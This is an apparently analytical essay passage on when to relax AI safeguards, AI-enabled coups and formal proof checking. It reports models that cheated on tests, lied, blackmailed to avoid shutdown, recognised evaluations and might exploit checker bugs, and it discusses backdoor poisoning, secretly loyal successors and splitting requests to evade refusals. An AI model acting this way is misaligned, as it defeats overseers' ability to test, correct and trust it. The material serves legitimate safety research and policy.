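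It is hard to prove that early success caused the later carelessness. Ward suggests overconfidence as one of several explanations, along with burnout. The evidence from the crewed space shuttle is more direct. Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000) summarises reviews from the same period, including the finding that cost-cutting and "reliance on past successes" were eroding the shuttle programme's management of risk.

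The nine successes in NASA's first ten cheap missions were weaker evidence than they looked. Even if each mission had only a 61% chance of success, there would be a 5% chance of nine or more successes in the first ten. Over all 16 missions, 63% succeeded, so NASA may never have been as good at cheap missions as its early record suggested.

Ward still considers the policy a success. All 16 missions together cost less than the Cassini probe to Saturn, a single traditional mission, and ten of them succeeded. This is a good argument when spacecraft are uncrewed, because a failure costs a known amount of money and NASA can try again. Ward concedes that people tolerate failure far less when there is a crew. Likewise, accepting more failures in return for more output is reasonable for AI safeguards against small, repairable mistakes, but not for safeguards against disasters.

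### How smallpox vaccination ended

Smallpox shows that a major safeguard can rightly be dropped after a success. In 1967, a scientific group of the World Health Organization (WHO) set out criteria for declaring the disease eradicated, more than a decade before anyone could apply them worldwide. As an expert committee restated them in 1971, the criteria required a country to go at least two years without a known case while actively searching for cases. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history of the campaign, describes thorough searches in which countries surveyed people for pockmarks, checked whether chickenpox cases were really smallpox, kept registers of rumours and offered rewards for reports.

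The 1967 meeting chose the two-year waiting period arbitrarily and without much discussion. It proved safe. Searchers in a few countries found outbreaks after they thought transmission had ended, but none more than 34 weeks later, about a third of the waiting period. WHO's smallpox staff eventually believed that one year was enough where surveillance was good, yet they kept to two. They also left the final judgment to experts who worked for neither the country concerned nor WHO, since WHO might seem to have an interest in declaring success.

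Countries that had once had smallpox were advised to keep vaccinating until eradication was certified worldwide. Routine vaccination ended quickly after the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The number of countries still doing it fell from 103 at the end of 1979 to seven at the end of 1981. But WHO kept a register of suspected cases and a reserve of vaccine, and it continued to supervise the laboratories that still held the virus. Laboratories remained a risk because the last known cases, in Birmingham in 1978, were linked to one.

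WHO had written criteria for malaria as well as smallpox, so the criteria alone don't explain why smallpox eradication went better. The order of steps also differed. With smallpox, the checks came before vaccination ended. With malaria, from 1961 a country could register as malaria-free after three years without transmission, but it had to go without general mosquito control for the last two. This was a reasonable way to test whether malaria would stay away without spraying, but it meant that countries dropped the safeguard to complete the test, and some did so without enough surveillance to notice the disease returning.

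Smallpox was also unusually easy to detect, because people who could pass it on were nearly always visibly ill. It had no animal hosts, and silent infections were rare and did not spread. If competent searchers found no cases for long enough, there was no smallpox. The same criterion would have been useless for tuberculosis, which can lie dormant for years. Much of the disagreement about AI safety is about whether bad tendencies in a model can be detected as reliably as smallpox could.

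### Is alignment nearly solved?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is encouraged by recent progress in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike was nervous in early 2025, when heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, was producing models that cheated on coding tests and lied. By the end of that year the trend had reversed. Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI puts the model under test into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges how it behaves. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on these audits than the models from that May, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

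Leike was most struck by how simple the remedies were. Some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added targeted training material, and from September 2025 this kind of behaviour in its new models fell to essentially zero. But Leike does not claim this solves the problem for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. People can still read and understand what today's models do, and they will need other methods when they can't. The plan is to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and have it solve the remaining problems.

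Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees about the present but is much more worried about what comes next. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that the failures so far have been the easy kind. The models that schemed did so openly, often writing out their bad reasons, so researchers could see the problem and check whether they had fixed it. More capable models will probably hide their scheming better. Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because an AI that does well at them may learn to gather resources and influence for their own sake. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. In late 2025, when there had been little such training to learn from, Hubinger still considered it the most serious danger.

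In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them. He accepts that more capable models have so far also been better aligned, but argues that developers are also giving them more important work and that alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up. If a new model makes half as many serious mistakes and each mistake does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half, even without any risk compensation. Barak also doubts that AI could simply take over alignment research, because the work needs many rounds of experiments and companies will be putting models to riskier uses in the meantime.

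All three would probably largely agree on whether an ordinary chatbot of early 2026 was safe to talk to. They differ on how far evidence from such chatbots applies to later systems. Leike expects change to be gradual enough for developers to adjust their safeguards. If Hubinger is right, models could keep doing well in audits until they learn to pass them for the wrong reasons. None of the three essays proposes dropping a safeguard, and Leike's optimism would not justify dropping one for models that people can no longer understand.

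### What clean tests can show

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure is *p* each time and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000.

In general, *n* clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. The bound looks small until people start using the model.

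| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | up to 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | up to 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the tests can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails thousands of times a day.

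Real tests usually prove less than this. If the 10,000 tests are small variations on 100 situations, they may be worth little more than 100 independent ones, and the bound rises towards 3%. The judge may also miss failures. And a model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only then. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves on those, while the judge notices a share *d* of the failures in the rest. The bound becomes

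3/[*n*(1 − *q*)*d*].

With *q* at 90% and *d* at 50%, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on inputs the model doesn't recognise as tests, or up to 600,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, no number of passes puts an upper bound on that rate, and the result is as uninformative as the Mars lander's test with the wrongly wired sensors.

Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. The model then noticed them less and behaved better. Anthropic also examined the model's internals and concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of its progress. This is reassuring about Opus 4.5, but it doesn't show how later models will behave, and Hubinger points out that models were getting better at recognising tests.

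A model that treats tests and real work alike can still fail in real work, because some users deliberately look for requests that break it and some jobs last much longer than any test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during staff use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, since a model that works on a problem for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and then restored limited access.

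### Watching models in use

If tests before release can't settle the question, developers also have to monitor models in use, which may become harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how today's oversight could weaken as models become more capable. Reading the reasoning a model writes as it works may not be enough. Hubinger expects this to reveal a model's aims only where the model needs to write them down to do the task, and thinks it would be an accident if it worked everywhere.

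Developers also use AI models to monitor other models. Barak argues that this is possible because models have shown little sign of scheming or colluding with each other, and considers this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far. If models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, since they already know a good deal about their own situation. Scheming would also undermine Leike's plan. If AI systems do the research that shows whether a safeguard is still needed, people have to be able to tell when the work is deliberately bad. Hubinger wants developers to make such sabotage as difficult as possible, as a second line of defence.

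OpenAI's pause shows that at least one company will sometimes withdraw access to a model when it sees bad results. The model's ability to work for longer led to failures that the existing tests had missed, which is a reason not to drop a safeguard for a new model just because the last one did well without it.

### An order for relaxing safeguards

Developers should first relax the safeguards they can restore the same day. For example, a developer that lets a model work for two hours without approval instead of one can easily go back to one. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is hard to undo because anyone may have copied them by the next morning. Giving an AI control over the training of its successors might be even harder to reverse if people lose the ability to check what it has done. These last two steps should come last, and a good record with steps that are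 easy to reverse isn't enough to justify them.

Starting small also produces evidence that tests can't. If a developer relaxes a limit for 1% of 100 million daily uses, it can observe a million real uses in a day. If none fails, the table's second row applies, this time to real use. But this works only if somebody would notice a failure, so monitoring and incident reporting should be the last safeguards removed. New York cut back its tuberculosis programme without good enough data to see the consequences, and some malaria programmes made the same mistake.

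Developers should drop safeguards one at a time, because each can make the others look unnecessary. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 harmful actions a day, and a filter and a monitor each stop 90% of whatever reaches them. Together they let 10 through. Without the filter, 100 would get through, and without either, 1,000 would. Someone who looks only at the 10 may conclude that the model hardly needs watching. But if the filter and the monitor always stop the same 900 actions, the developer can remove one of them without letting more through. A developer can tell which is the case before removing either one by running both on every action and counting what each catches that the other misses.

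The wait between steps depends on how long past failures took to discover. The smallpox campaign waited about three times as long as its slowest discovery had taken. An AI developer could also record how long its failures take to discover, although the right multiple is a guess, and a much more capable model may need a new record.

The evidence for relaxing safeguards should come from people who gain nothing if they are relaxed. It should also come from more than one kind of method, particularly if AI does much of the checking. A reader of Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas research done by copies of one model, or by closely related models, may repeat the same mistake. A thousand audits by such systems could therefore provide no more evidence than one. An auditor who uses a different model, or who can inspect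 the model's internal workings, adds more than another thousand audits by the same systems would.

The means of restoring a relaxed safeguard also need maintenance. After eradication, WHO kept enough smallpox vaccine for about 300 million people, and storing and testing it cost only about $24,000 a year. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, from the same official history, the store in New Delhi could not hold its temperature and flooded in heavy rain, and six batches elsewhere in the stock had lost strength. WHO found these problems because it checked the stock. If a company keeps human reviewers on call in case its AI monitors fail, they could also lose their skill without anyone noticing, so the company should sometimes have them do the job. It should also write down what result would make it restore the old safeguard, before anyone has a product that depends on the answer.

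### The price of waiting

Each of these conditions takes time to meet, but keeping a safeguard too long also does harm. Smallpox vaccine occasionally killed people, and once the disease was gone, vaccination had no benefit to offset those deaths. Many countries kept vaccinating soldiers after 1980 for political reasons, and in several of them new recruits infected people at home with the vaccine virus. In the United States, some doctors still used the vaccine as a doubtful treatment for herpes, and a few patients suffered severe complications. An AI safeguard kept too long may harm people less visibly, but it still deprives them of what the system could have done for them.

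Developers and regulators could make this worse by demanding the same proof for everything. After 10,000 clean tests, the cautious worst case is 30,000 failures a day. If each failure is a clumsy answer that costs someone a dollar, the losses are at most $30,000 a day, and it would be foolish to delay a useful product for more tests. If each failure could do a million dollars of damage, the losses could reach $30 billion a day. Developers could therefore remove the safeguard against clumsy answers years before the one against million-dollar failures.

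Different circumstances can also justify relaxing safeguards at different times. North America and many European countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination before the global declaration of eradication, while countries where smallpox had been common continued it. Both choices were probably right, since a country with good hospitals and little chance of an outbreak had less to gain from each dose. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to draft letters can relax its safeguards on less evidence than a laboratory handling dangerous viruses should require.

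Even a fallback safeguard can eventually be dropped. In March 1986, more than seven years after the Birmingham outbreak, WHO's expert committee concluded that the world no longer needed the smallpox vaccine reserve.

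## How obedient AI could concentrate power

If alignment works, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers ask and developers relax safeguards only when they should, the main danger comes from the controllers. For example, a general who commands obedient drones doesn't have to persuade pilots to follow orders.

Barak, who works at OpenAI, starts from this assumption in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). Barak defines solving alignment as training AI systems of any level of intelligence to follow the intent of their instructions and to report accurately on what they did and why. The systems don't have to love humanity or be incapable of harm. Barak thinks the world can cope with some bad AI if responsible people control the vast majority of the computing power AI runs on and defenders prepare.

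Barak worries about arms races, surveillance states and social upheaval, and also about obedient AI. He doubts that any government would knowingly deploy an AI that might behave like Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the American government, Mark Felt, who leaked secrets about Watergate, or Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

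### Instructions, laws and values

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), by O'Keefe and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, gives a more ordinary hypothetical example, in which AI agents at the American tax agency pick the government's political opponents for audits. An AI aligned only to its controller's instructions would do this if told to, and it might leave no record that a victim could use in court. The paper calls such systems "AI henchmen".

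An AI aligned to the law would refuse illegal orders, but it might still carry out a cruel order that was legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats obedience to law as a minimum standard for good behaviour. Someone also has to decide which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues have in mind laws made by legitimate democratic institutions, but in a dictatorship, an AI designed the same way could enforce the dictator's decrees.

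An AI aligned to broader human interests could also refuse a cruel order. But someone has to choose its values, and an article in Lawfare points out that, at present, employees of the AI companies mostly do this. If they choose badly and the AI resists correction, its values may be impossible to change later.

Companies currently mix these approaches. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a "chain of command" in which a model obeys the platform it runs on, then the developer who built the application, then the user. OpenAI's rules also require its models to comply with applicable laws.

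Adam Jones, of the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, lists three problems that would remain even if every AI did what its creators intended: coordination between companies racing to develop AI, the loss of people's economic leverage, and the distribution of power. Industrial Revolution machines made workers more productive, but advanced AI might replace them, so whoever controls it could control most of what the world produces. Jones expects military and political dominance to follow. Publishing the models wouldn't necessarily help, because the people with the most computing power would gain the most from them.

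### How a coup could need fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take control of a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

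They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, someone plotting a coup no longer needs their consent. Autonomous weapons matter most, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out. Afterwards, strikes would achieve little, and the new ruler could replace even the supporters who helped.

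As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If copies of one AI model do the work of 95 of those people, the copies will probably all respond to an order in the same way, so the plot depends on five people and one model.

| Who carries out the plot | Chance that nobody refuses |
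|---|---|
| 100 people | 0.6% |
| 5 people and a model that always obeys | 77% |
| 5 people and a model with a 90% chance of refusing | 7.7% |
| 5 people and a model with a 99.5% chance of refusing | 0.4% |

To protect against a plot as well as the 95 people it replaced, the model must have a more than 99% chance of refusing. Plotters can also reword an order until the model accepts it. People don't decide independently, though. Soldiers may wait to see which side is winning, which makes large plots easier than in the first row.

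Who ends up in power depends on whom the AI obeys. A head of state could openly press for military systems that put the leader's orders first. A company's chief executive could have the AI systems that do the company's research secretly make the next generation loyal to the executive. That generation would pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces were using weapons that served the executive.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could also give a few insiders an advantage. Once AI speeds up AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and those insiders could have millions of expert-level AI systems working for them. They could use these systems to hack into the army's robots, or to develop weapons without human staff who might expose the plan. A large lead would also make it harder for outsiders to find secret loyalties in the systems.

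In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that such a model lets fewer people cause targeted disruption. That is plausible, but disrupting a country is much easier than governing it, and withholding the model from the public also kept it away from outside plotters.

The evidence on secret loyalties is less direct. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. A secretly loyal AI would have to do far more, pursuing someone's aims in many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and skill for this but might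 soon have them.

The least certain step is from capable software to physical force. An army would have to deploy many autonomous weapons that answer to one person, and its tests would have to miss this. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious but think competition could rush them. Their argument about incentives is reasonable, but there is no case yet to test it against.

### Why plotters need alignment

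Coup plotters have a good reason not to use an AI they can't trust. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that most people would oppose a coup, so its leader would have to rely on AI with few people to check it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself, a risk that better alignment removes for the plotter.

Secret loyalties depend even more on alignment. An AI that secretly serves one person and passes that loyalty down through several generations of successors would be very difficult to build. If the loyalty drifted, the final system might be dangerous, or useless to its owner.

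Whether this makes an alignment breakthrough a net loss depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be. Suppose a breakthrough cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of a human takeover from 1% to 10%. If both are equally bad, the expected loss stays the same. If an AI takeover destroys all of the future's value and a human one destroys a tenth of it, the expected loss falls from 10.1% to 2%. The breakthrough still does good in that case, but the loss would have fallen to 1.1% if the chance of a human takeover had stayed at 1%. Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might be even worse than one by AI, which would make the breakthrough in this example a net loss.

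One reader concluded from the milder assumption that a human coup might be the best available outcome if it prevented an AI takeover. Another participant replied that if an AI seizes a country and hands it to the person plotting the coup, alignment was probably going well, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. This seems mostly right, although a misaligned AI could also serve a human ruler while doing so furthered its goals.

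### Could the AI refuse?

The table assumes that a model might refuse an order, and some people want to make sure that it would refuse unlawful ones. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions and is personally liable for breaking the law, even on orders. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties but not rights.

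Punishment won't enforce an AI's legal duties in the usual way. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders Seal Team Six to kill a political rival. Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying, but an AI has no inborn fear of prison. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that companies may not want to build in penalties that would lose them business, and that very capable agents might be impossible to switch off. *Law-Following AI* therefore recommends building obedience to law into the agent from the start, much as a speed bump slows drivers even when no police are watching.

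Anthropic has tried a broader approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. They want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

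Anthropic also writes the constitution that tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* accepts that the document must stay easy to amend for now, because the questions are new and the answers may be wrong. But whoever controls the amendments could delete the refusal. A political constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, and Lawfare observes that Claude's isn't designed to do this. Developers may also keep internal versions of a model that help with anything, which would let a plotter avoid the refusals. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested never making such versions. The reply was that companies could plausibly make them only for particular tests and delete them afterward.

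In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, Barak argues that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is doomed to fail. He wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself when to leak secrets, and he thinks it is undemocratic for companies to build one that does. He adds that soldiers need weapons that follow predictable rules, and that an AI on a classified network, unlike a human worker, can't go home and learn from the news what it has been part of.

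The objection to leaking is weaker against refusing, since an AI that declines to shoot protesters takes no new action of its own. But both are harder when the AI lacks context. A plotter could ask one copy of a model for a map of government buildings, another for a timetable of guard changes and a third for a plan to move vehicles, and each request might look innocent.

### Helping the watchers

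Barak would rather use AI to strengthen oversight. People can erase an AI monitor's memory, so they could let it read more classified material than they would show any human inspector, who can't forget a secret. It could also read through large volumes of documents that someone had hoped would go unread. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes a similar hope that law-abiding AI systems that report suspicious activity could help maintain a balance of power. This would restore some of the checks on power that the table lists as lost, provided the monitors didn't all share the same hidden loyalty.

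AI may also make institutions harder to attack. Barak expects it to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because a hospital or a city hall could afford AI staff to install patches and watch its network all day. He also argues that defenders can win in many areas if good actors have more computing power than bad ones. These arguments are much less reassuring about a coup, where the attacker may be the president or the head of the company with the most computing power. Better cybersecurity would still make the army's robots harder for outsiders to hack.

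The institutions that oversee the government also have to keep up with its use of AI. Barak thinks American courts and the legislature have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. An agency that uses AI to make thousands of decisions a day can overwhelm a court that reviews them by hand, even if every judge is honest.

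In his essay, Barak sorts bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control, concentrated power, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which several smaller problems combine. He considers the "hot mess" the most likely way for things to go very badly. In one of his scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to national security and the laboratories' own research. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first.

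In this scenario, nobody plans to seize power, but the government concentrates AI in a few hands by restricting access to prevent misuse. A reader of Jones's list would accept that concentration, because a single vengeful owner of superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe. Barak prefers wide access with close monitoring, and argues that AI reliable enough to train its successor or defend a country should be reliable enough for the public. That doesn't quite follow because, as Barak partly concedes, a laboratory doesn't have to worry about a billion strangers trying to misuse its model. But his case for limiting restrictions to specific, measurable risks is strong, particularly when the people imposing them would keep access for themselves.

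### Who would have to act first

One of the clearest remedies Congress could adopt is to fund government AI agents only if agencies first show, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who suggest this condition, care most about agents that investigate, prosecute or imprison people. A majority would have to pass such a condition while the executive still depends on Congress for money and on human officials for work.

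The rule could fail depending on who decides what the law means. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the rule would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If an agent had to accept the president's interpretation, a memo might be enough to make an order lawful. A test would therefore need to include orders with false legal justifications.

Barak proposes that the public be able to request the prompts and communications of government AI under freedom of information law. Such requests would reveal little about classified programmes, which American law largely exempts. Those programmes would need inspectors with security clearance and AI monitors that report to someone outside the agency they watch.

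AI companies would have to divide authority so that no executive acting alone could change a model's training or instructions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and audits of training data and finished models, but say that all these defences remain underdeveloped and that market incentives alone probably won't fix this. They want American intelligence agencies to test the companies' security. Such tests could expose a foreign spy or a disloyal employee, but a president who wanted a secretly loyal AI would be in charge of the testers. Courts, legislators, journalists and independent auditors therefore need access to strong models too, and a budget to run them.

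Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many such protections. They have more faith in protections that no one can remove alone, such as government oversight of companies and terms of service that the software enforces. Like Bostrom, they want leaders to commit early, before any of them knows who will be ahead. Some people in the industry were already worried in 2017. According to *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk that year against a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

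Fear of someone else's coup can also lead to more concentrated power. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* warned that leaders might install their own allies to supervise AI companies and describe this as protection against a coup. A supervisor whom the president can dismiss at will is a weak check on the president, so any law that creates the post should also specify who can appoint and remove the supervisor.

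## What cheap verification would settle and what it would leave unchecked

Supervisors have to judge claims from companies that know their own systems far better than any outsider. Computers can already check mathematical proofs, even when nobody trusts the author. AI is making this much easier, and some researchers hope to check software, AI systems and even treaties in a similar way.

### How a proof checker works

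Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and each step must follow one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule lets the author conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Only the kernel has to be correct, since it applies the same rules whether the author is a careless student, a liar or an AI that nobody understands. Lean's developers (2026) encourage other people to write competing kernels, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

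Running the check is quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent kernel accepted the whole 175,187-file proof in under 28 minutes. The slow part has always been rewriting a human proof in enough detail for a computer to follow. Hales's team spent about a decade doing this for the Kepler conjecture, but AI now does comparable work in days.

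Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote a Lean proof of it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the copies lost track of the project, but the copies succeeded once they shared a map of which theorems depended on which.

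In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's agents took 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which *n* on-off switches have to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. According to the hypothesis, any method that always solves the puzzle needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. Both companies' papers give a method that needs only

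2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)

steps. This exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, which contradicts the hypothesis. Both companies also published Lean proofs. OpenAI's covers a slightly slower method, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. That is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

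### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to check that it is the statement people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short, natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

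Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof goes through. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean files in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose files don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the main theorem was checked, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed it was.

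Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones describing the most exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's success in proving it. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since an error in the list of groups would probably have made the statement false. A proof would be much weaker evidence that a new theorem, or a claim that a company's software is secure, had been stated correctly. Anthropic avoided the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Lean's main library, which human experts check.

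A correct statement can also imply less than it seems to. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result. But he calculated that the new method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so the refutation matters a great deal to theory but won't speed up any program anyone will run.

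The proof a computer checks can differ from the one people read. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's model took 17 hours to translate and check its proof about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI may change the argument to produce something Lean accepts. This doesn't make the theorem false, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough, but the Lean proof can't confirm that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also proved that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers every possible text, though, and people usually need to agree on only a page or two of definitions.

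### Bugs in verified software

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The programmer had Claude attack the program, and more than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code. That is impressive because such errors have been a problem in ordinary compression programs for decades.

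It did find two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte file could crash the program if it listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The agents had never proved anything about the code that reads that size. The other bug was in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume is correct.

The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. Users would soon notice that such a program didn't compress anything. But if a government asked for proof that an AI system never leaks personal data, a system that leaked the data in a different encoding might meet a badly written specification, and the mistake would be much harder to notice.

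Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with the help of AI, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar could get a proof past both kernels by also exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to Lean's release notes (2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a flaw outside the kernel.

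These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs by people who want the right answer, because an honest mistake will rarely happen to trigger one. They matter more when the author gains from having a proof accepted, whether or not it is correct. An AI that developers reward for every accepted proof might look for such bugs, and checking its proofs with several kernels helps only if it can't find a bug in each of them.

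### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of checking to the actions of AI systems. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. People wouldn't have to understand the AI, just as they don't have to trust the author of a Lean proof.

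The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan of *n* steps safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the plan should then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *ε* at one in a thousand, this is 99% for a plan of 10 steps but only 37% for one of 1,000. Short plans are therefore much easier to guarantee, and the AI could stop for a new check after each one.

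In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal replaces one problem with another, showing that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. In a separate paper, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposed that DNA-synthesis machines should require proof that whatever they produce is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even small AI models are far too large to verify. This is less of a problem for Dalrymple and colleagues, who can verify what an AI proposes to do without verifying the AI.

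Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar objection about the physical world. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they had no proof that the lander would touch down safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop its computer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if no one knows the temperature. Engineers could also monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup whenever what happens doesn't match the model's predictions.

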